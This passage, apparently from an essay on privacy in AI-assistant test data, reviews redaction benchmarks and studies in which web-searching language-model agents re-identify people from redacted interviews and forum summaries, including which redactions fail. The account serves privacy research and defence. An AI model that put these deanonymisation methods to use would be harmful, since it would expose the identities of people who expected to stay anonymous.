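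Builders can instead discard whole records that look sensitive, which leaves the remaining text natural but changes the mix of requests. A test without requests about health, money or family arguments overstates an assistant's success rate if the assistant handles them worse than other requests, and understates it if the assistant handles them better. Reweighting can't correct either error because none of these requests are left to weight.

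Discarding a record can also leave the records around it unexplained. If Isobel's message about a diagnosis is removed, nothing in the log explains Gwen's reply, "so sorry, ring me tonight", or an entry for a hospital visit. The gap may also look like a period of silence. Tang and colleagues' privacy filter could have had this effect in ProAgentBench.

### How well models and people redact

A similar selection effect shaped *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well programs and models redact documents. The researchers found that every public collection of computer logs they looked at contained only harmless material, so they generated their own. Of the test's 200 documents, 101 come from real sources and 99 are synthetic, including all of the emails, code, logs and terminal sessions.

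The researchers marked some details as mandatory to redact, such as passwords, and others as dependent on context. The score is roughly:

mandatory details covered / (all mandatory details + penalties for needless or sloppy redaction)

If a document has ten details that must be redacted, and a program redacts nine of them along with three harmless phrases, it scores about 9/13, or 0.69. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the sensitive details remain. Leaving a context-dependent detail unredacted normally doesn't lower the score.

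| System | All documents | Emails | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter, a small specialised model | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Newer models may do better, but the weak results on logs matter for assistants because a test needs a record of which apps and tools an agent used. The small model's score also matters, because someone who wants to redact an inbox before it leaves their computer needs a model that can run there.

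In a study with 85 participants, people also missed about 10% of the mandatory details and redacted about 6% of the harmless text. They redacted 48% of the context-dependent details, but some participants redacted nearly all of them and others almost none. Two careful people could therefore produce very different versions of Gwen's inbox. On the 48 documents used to compare people with models, the participants' pooled choices scored 0.77, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.81.

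The synthetic emails probably contain more sensitive details than ordinary ones. Brynjólfsson and colleagues chose not to use the Enron emails partly because they were short and seldom sensitive. They also had to correct unrealistic patterns in the model-generated details, such as the repeated surname Okafor, account numbers like 123456 and many log entries timed exactly on the hour. They say they haven't formally measured how realistic the corrected details are.

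A more basic limit is that the test assumes nobody will combine a redacted document with information from elsewhere. It doesn't measure whether a reader could still identify the person, or whether a program treats two references to the same person consistently.

### One missed detail is enough

In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could redact more flexibly by following instructions about what to remove, blur or keep. They drew the test records from 1.4 million synthetic ones they had generated, including medical notes, calendars and text messages. A model might have to change "March 3rd, 2024" to "early March", "this spring" or "recently", depending on how much the user wants to reveal.

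A second model then tried to guess each hidden detail from the edited text. If its guess was at least as close to the truth as its guess from the original text, the redaction had failed. GPT-5 produced these results:

| | Easier records | Harder records |
|---|---|---|
| Details successfully hidden | 90% | 79% |
| Records with every targeted detail hidden | 74% | 16% |
| Records with every targeted detail hidden and everything else required still there | 70% | 13% |

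The harder records are those on which the researchers' own redaction program had failed, so 13% isn't an estimate for ordinary documents. The difference between the first two rows matters more, because a model can hide most of the details and still leave one in many of the records, and one may be enough to identify someone. The most common failure was leaving a detail in word for word. Names and dates caused the most trouble.

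An archive multiplies this problem. If Gwen's records mention identifying details 5,000 times and a program catches 99.9% of them, five remain.

Kim and colleagues also trained a model small enough to run on a user's device. It fully succeeded on 72.5% of the easier records, slightly more than GPT-5, and 12.4% of the harder ones. The training and test records came from closely related pipelines, which may have helped it. But on a separate collection, with redactions written by people, it did as well as a model trained on that collection.

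### How ordinary details identify someone

An archive can identify its owner even when every name is gone. Suppose Gwen's city has a million people, and her messages reveal three facts about her. She lives in a district with 1 in 50 of the residents, plays in a brass band, as 1 in 200 people there do, and has her birthday on 9 March, which she shares with about 1 in 365. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who match all three is

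1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/365 ≈ 0.27

The district and the band alone would leave about 100 people. With the birthday added, the expected number of matches besides Gwen is also about 0.27, and the chance of no other match is about 76%. More people would match if the facts were related, for instance if the band recruited mostly from her district. The calculation shows only that she is probably the only match. To name her, someone would still need to find out who lives in that district, plays in the band and has that birthday.

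In 2006, AOL inadvertently showed how easy it can be to identify people from logs that omit their names. It published about 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users for research, replacing each user's name with a number. Reporters from *The New York Times* looked at the searches of user 4417749. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) recounts that these included landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a nearby housing development, and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers. AOL took the file down within days, but people had already copied it.

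### Re-identification by language models

Language models with web search have made this kind of investigation much cheaper. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews with scientists that seemed to discuss published work, and linked six of them to specific publications. Some of these were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

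Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, believe they identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection, but neither study had a list of the true identities. In another experiment, they could check their results because they used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts. An agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the users, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. The researchers say these profiles were much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts, since people who link to their own profiles aren't trying to hide.

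*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) compared several forms of redaction. Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, so the correct names were known. The table gives the average success rate of 12 model set-ups on 143 of these interviews, chosen from those in which at least one model had already identified the person.

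| Treatment of the interview | People correctly identified |
|---|---|
| No further redaction | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a specially trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking is the standard method for large releases, but it did little here because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job and a project. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews. Adding false details worked much better, but some models dismissed the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. Wen and Li also warn that a defence can shift the harm to an unrelated person by leading an attacker to name them instead.

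These rates don't apply to people in general, because everyone in the test had a public web page and the interviews drew on it. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 real interviews, they found only 43 matches they could verify (3.4%). The two results aren't directly comparable, because some correct matches among the real interviews may have been impossible to verify and a single, fairly small model did the searching. But the difference suggests that synthetic data can distort estimates of privacy risk as well as scores.

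Gwen's risk would depend on who read her records. A stranger couldn't find "the Undertaker" on the web, because only she and Isobel use the name. But a colleague at the veterinary practice could recognise her records from one week of rearranged meetings, however well a program had replaced the names.

### Realistic details are often identifying ones

Idiosyncratic habits are useful for recognising people. Lermen and colleagues give "never capitalizes sentences" as an example of information that can help match two accounts, and Gwen's habit of rarely capitalising anything could be used in the same way.

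Several mildly unusual habits can together be as revealing as one rare habit. Gwen has her own habits with nicknames, unread messages and duplicate contacts. If 3% of people share each habit, and the habits are unrelated, only about 27 people in a million have all three. An attacker would need another source that shows the same habits, such as a public account or emails she has sent, but many people leave that kind of evidence.

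Some kinds of mess are safer to release than others. A courier notice reveals little about its recipient once the address and order number are removed, and millions of people have duplicate contacts. Timing is riskier. A pattern of bursts and pauses may be fairly harmless if the dates have been shifted, but times combined with places are not. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four pairs of times and places were enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset.

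A builder who redacts heavily will therefore tend to keep the shared clutter and lose the individual habits. Clutter is already fairly easy to add to a synthetic corpus, but a nickname like "the Undertaker" is hard to invent, so heavy redaction removes much of what made the real records worth collecting. An audit like the one for RealClawBench, which found no remaining identifiers or credentials, can't rule out that someone would recognise the owner from what is left.

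### Consent, controlled access and data minimisation

When Li reported the results to Anthropic, the company answered that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised those who wanted anonymity not to share identifying information. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This is reasonable if participants understood it, but Li points out that the interviewer had assured people in the largest group that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them.

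Consent is harder to give for an inbox than for an interview. Someone preparing for an interview can decide what to leave out, but Gwen can't remember everything in ten years of messages, and she can't consent for Isobel or Deane. Even in the interviews, some scientists criticised colleagues who were not asked for consent. The risk can also increase after people consent. Li notes that unpublished work described in the interviews may become identifiable once it is published, and that future models may search better. Gwen could withdraw her consent, but she couldn't retrieve the copies that others had already made.

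Controlled access limits who can make copies. Wen and Li haven't released their interviews or the list of names, and they are designing a service that would let researchers run tests without receiving the data. The service could preserve more of the data's natural messiness than a public release. But its operators would still hold the records, and an agent under test could reveal details in its answers. If the agent runs on another company's servers, the records must be sent to that company too. Outside researchers would also find it harder to spot errors in an answer key. Differential privacy protects published statistics, but it doesn't make individual records safe to read.

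Model providers could also have their models refuse to identify people. In Wen and Li's test, an instruction to respect privacy lowered the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search. Two of the most successful models have downloadable weights, so their makers can't control how others use them.

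Data minimisation means collecting or releasing only what a task needs, preferably after removing the rest on the user's device. It works well for a narrow task. To test whether an assistant can find the time of Gwen's meeting, a builder might keep the three calendar entries and the text from Deane, and discard the other messages. But the method removes noise first, and a test of how well an assistant copes with clutter needs the newsletters, the old spreadsheets and the messages about other people's accountants. Each of these may reveal something about Gwen or somebody she knows.
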